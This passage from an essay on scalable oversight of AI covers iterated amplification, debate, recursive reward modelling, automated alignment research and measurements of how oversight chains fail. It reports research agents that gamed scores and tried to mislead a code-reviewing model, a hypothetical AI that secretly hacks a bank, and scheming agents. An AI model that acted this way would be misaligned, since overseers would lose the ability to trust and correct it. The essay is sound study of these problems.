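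The overseers can use the stronger models too, because Christiano's ceiling Ω applies only to chains that start from people and their tools. If the model at 95 is aligned, a group of its copies might reach 110. Oversight then requires each round of amplification to add more capability than the next round of training does, but it doesn't require amplification to reach arbitrary capability. The group at 110 could oversee a model at 105 but perhaps not one at 120, so the developers would have to train in smaller steps. But if amplification adds nothing at this level, the group is no better than a single copy, and even a small training step puts the new model ahead of its overseers.

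### Whether alignment survives being put together

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that a group of aligned agents is itself aligned. He drew on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for handling the symbols. Searle argued that the whole system can't understand Chinese because the person doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand it, and by the same reasoning, a system may be misaligned even if all its parts are aligned. For example, when the system orders at a restaurant, the person in the room can't express their own taste in food. Letting people inside such a system break the rules when something looks wrong wouldn't help, because they don't know what the system is doing.

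Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. His plan was to build weak agents without harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This reasonably answers the general objection, but it requires knowing which combinations are safe. Asking ten copies to discuss a plan seems safer than searching through a million plans for the one they rate highest, but it probably also adds less ability.

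Harm can also arise without a large search. In an example from Zhu's FAQ, one group of agents wants to raise YouTube's revenue and sets the subgoal of increasing views. Another group, which doesn't know why more views are wanted, meets the subgoal by counting every view three times. Telling the second group the purpose would prevent this mistake, but Zhu lists preserving alignment through amplification as an open problem.

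*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single aligned models with teams of them on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams' solutions were more useful but less aligned. These results support Yudkowsky's warning, although an ordinary business team would not be expected to have the safeguards that Christiano wanted. They do show that developers can't assume a team of aligned models will itself be aligned.

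Dai had a different worry, that splitting tasks into small pieces keeps people from using much of what they know. A translator draws on her knowledge of a language when she reads a whole sentence in context, but she can't use much of it if she sees one word at a time. Dai argued that being helpful works the same way. To carry out a request properly, a person forms a picture of who is asking, guesses what they meant, and weighs their wishes against their values. People can't explain how they do most of this. If developers cut tasks into small pieces so that nothing in them can manipulate the overseer, the overseer may be unable to use that knowledge and so may interpret requests too literally.

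The amplified system could relearn what it lost by reading books or questioning people. Dai objected that this brings back the original choice, because long conversations could manipulate the people who answer and short ones might not contain enough information. He gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks a bank, not realising that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence, and a failure of corrigibility only if the AI hid the hack to avoid being corrected. He expected a competent system to avoid such mistakes, and thought they would usually be too small to stop people from correcting it. That may be true of a single bank hack, but safety then depends on the overseer's competence as well as its intentions, and a capability ceiling limits that competence.

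### Knowing what the model knows

Ascription universality, which Christiano defined in 2019, requires an overseer to know whatever the computation it oversees knows. Suppose a trading model detects signs that a supplier is about to go bankrupt and sells the supplier's shares to the pension fund for its operator's employees. The sale is profitable, so an overseer will approve it unless they can find out what the model detected about the supplier.

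This differs from unlimited capability in both directions. The overseer of a chess program doesn't need to know any chemistry. Christiano also expected overseers to have access to the model's internals, so an overseer who couldn't have spotted the bankruptcy alone might still find it by looking there.

Conversely, a very capable overseer might pick better investments than the trading model by a different method and still fail to learn what the model had detected about the supplier. So a proof that amplification reaches a high level of ability, or that it has a ceiling, would not settle whether amplified overseers are safe.

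The demand is still hard to meet for models trained with RLVR. Their weights may contain what they learned from millions of graded attempts, and an overseer would have to recover the relevant parts with modest resources. Zhu's FAQ lists producing understandable descriptions of arbitrary reasoning as a major open problem. If overseers could do this, they could also use the model's knowledge to do the model's job, so universality would help make amplification competitive as well as safe.

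### What each fault would mean for oversight

Debate and *recursive reward modelling* are the main alternatives to iterated amplification. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train models to help them judge work, then use that help to decide which behaviour to reward in the next model. To judge the design of a bridge, for example, an engineer might use one model to check the loads and another to look for missing costs. The possible faults Dai raised affect these proposals differently.

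If the fault lies in language models, it affects amplification more than debate or recursive reward modelling, because amplification needs models both to split up questions and to answer the parts. A debate produces a winner, so training can improve the debaters even where a model gains nothing from working alone, and a human judge doesn't share the models' fault. Recursive reward modelling can train each helper on human ratings, or on exact answers where they exist. Developers might be able to repair the fault in all three cases, but until they do, RLVR may make models more capable than their overseers.

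A limit on human reasoning would be harder to get around. Amplification of imitated people would reach the same limit as HCH. Debaters could use ideas that no person would have thought of, but a debate has to end in a claim that a person can judge, and some ideas may not break down into such claims. The engineer with two helpers has the same problem if she can't follow the report on the loads. She can only trust it or ignore it, and she isn't overseeing the work in either case.

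A limit on reasoning itself may be the least damaging to oversight, because it also applies to the overseen model. Whatever that model knows beyond the limit must come from an outside signal, such as laboratory results. Developers could give the same results to the amplified group, to both debaters and their judge, or to the engineer's helpers. The overseers still wouldn't equal the model in practice, since it may have used months of computation to analyze those results. But part of the problem would become sharing evidence, which people know how to do.

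### Judging without producing

If amplification can't produce work as good as the model's, the overseer may only need to judge the model's work. Judging is often easier, but Song and colleagues found that a fixed checker helped less as the model writing the answers got stronger. The same problem applies when a model improves faster than its overseer.

Safety also requires a harder kind of judgment than capability does. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and confirm that it works, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano's solution was an overseer that is smarter than the model and can see into its reasoning, which he hoped to get from induction and amplification. Judging therefore can't replace amplification in his proposal, because the proposal relies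 on amplification to produce the overseer that does the judging.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about companies' plans to have AI agents do alignment research. In these plans, Agent N helps people work out whether Agent N+1 is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), and N+1 then does the same for N+2. This is the same induction, with research in place of audits. The paper argues that the induction can fail even if no agent sabotages the work, because the research can contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then deploy a misaligned model believing it was safe.

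The main concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. Training agents on human approval makes the problem worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones people don't catch.

Combining evidence can also introduce errors. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%, or about a million times higher. An overall assessment that treats the errors as independent can therefore be badly wrong even if every paper is correct about its own uncertainty.

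Bowkis and colleagues argue that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all lack a satisfactory way to combine answers whose errors are related. They also point out that some subquestions will still depend on judgment, and that experts disagree on them. Splitting a question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

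### Measurements of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop or expose a Houdini. Each model got one Elo rating, the kind of score chess players have, as a Guard and another as a Houdini. With ratings G and H, the Guard wins with probability

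1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The researchers then estimated how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, using ability scores from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. From this they calculated what happens if a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and although smaller steps are easier, taking more of them gives more chances to fail. The table shows the results for the best number of steps when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

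| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's score looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The trends are more informative. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved faster than the Guards, though mostly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors rather than hiding them better.

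The exact percentages are weak evidence about real oversight because the models were instructed to misbehave. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that winning a game is enough to make the next model trustworthy, whereas real overseers would have to train it to be trustworthy. The most useful result is that extra steps don't always help. When the Houdini has the advantage at equal general ability, the best chain usually has a single step.

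Two studies from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ask whether an overseer could succeed without being ahead. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They measured the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

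If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, and one trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%, the result is 0.75, because the last student recovers 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the first student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23 by this measure on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

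This suggests that a weak overseer can sometimes bring out what a strong model already knows. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. The student was never trained on those labels, but they determined which methods were kept. A developer whose model is more capable than every overseer has no such server. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

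The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), concerns alignment directly. It covers ten failures with existing tests, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for ways to train a small model out of it and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

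The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

One part of the study is a small test of amplification. When the agents working on sycophancy couldn't read each other's results, their score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. Working together seems to have helped, although each condition had only one run. The tests also scored every method, so the agents had an outside signal throughout.

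The experiment closest to the induction had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and an automated audit scored the results. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

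This is the best evidence so far that a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But the two models were very close in capability. On Epoch AI's index, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158, an improvement that has recently taken the best models about six weeks. The early version had also already had some training on alignment. And Sonnet 5 had been optimising against the same audit that scored the result, so a failure that the audit misses would not show up in either audit score.

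Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases in the main experiment. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its code. None of these methods became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer using RLVR would need to know.

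### What a developer gives up

A safe method does little good if developers abandon it for a faster one. Yudkowsky observed that a team that doesn't care about hidden side effects can take a test of whether the program works and "let rip", while a careful team has to solve new problems first. He thought such difficulties could easily add two years of development, which is nearly twice the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

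A developer who used only a closed loop would give up a great deal of capability in mathematics and code. Even on small Knights and Knaves puzzles, training with correct labels beat the closed loop, and much larger systems have gained far more from checkers. The developer would give up less on tasks such as giving advice, where no exact checker exists, because rivals can't use RLVR directly on those tasks either.

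Christiano's proposal lets developers use reinforcement learning. In Zhu's account, imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the assurance of alignment comes from reinforcement learning in which the amplified group helps set the rewards. A developer could therefore use RLVR for ability and amplification for oversight. The audits might be affordable, since checking one action in 10,000 adds 10% to the cost if each audit costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary action. Designing safety training is also getting cheaper, at least for failures that researchers can measure. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour on each agent and paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

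The larger disadvantage is delay. If the overseer must stay ahead, the developer has to stop training the next model whenever the amplified version of the current one can't keep up. The final model could be as capable as a rival's, but it would arrive later. Zhu's FAQ describes a race between two countries that both know the danger but won't limit the power of their AI. They might accept a short delay. But if amplification has a hard ceiling, the delay is permanent, and the country that keeps its promise to stay below the ceiling loses the race.
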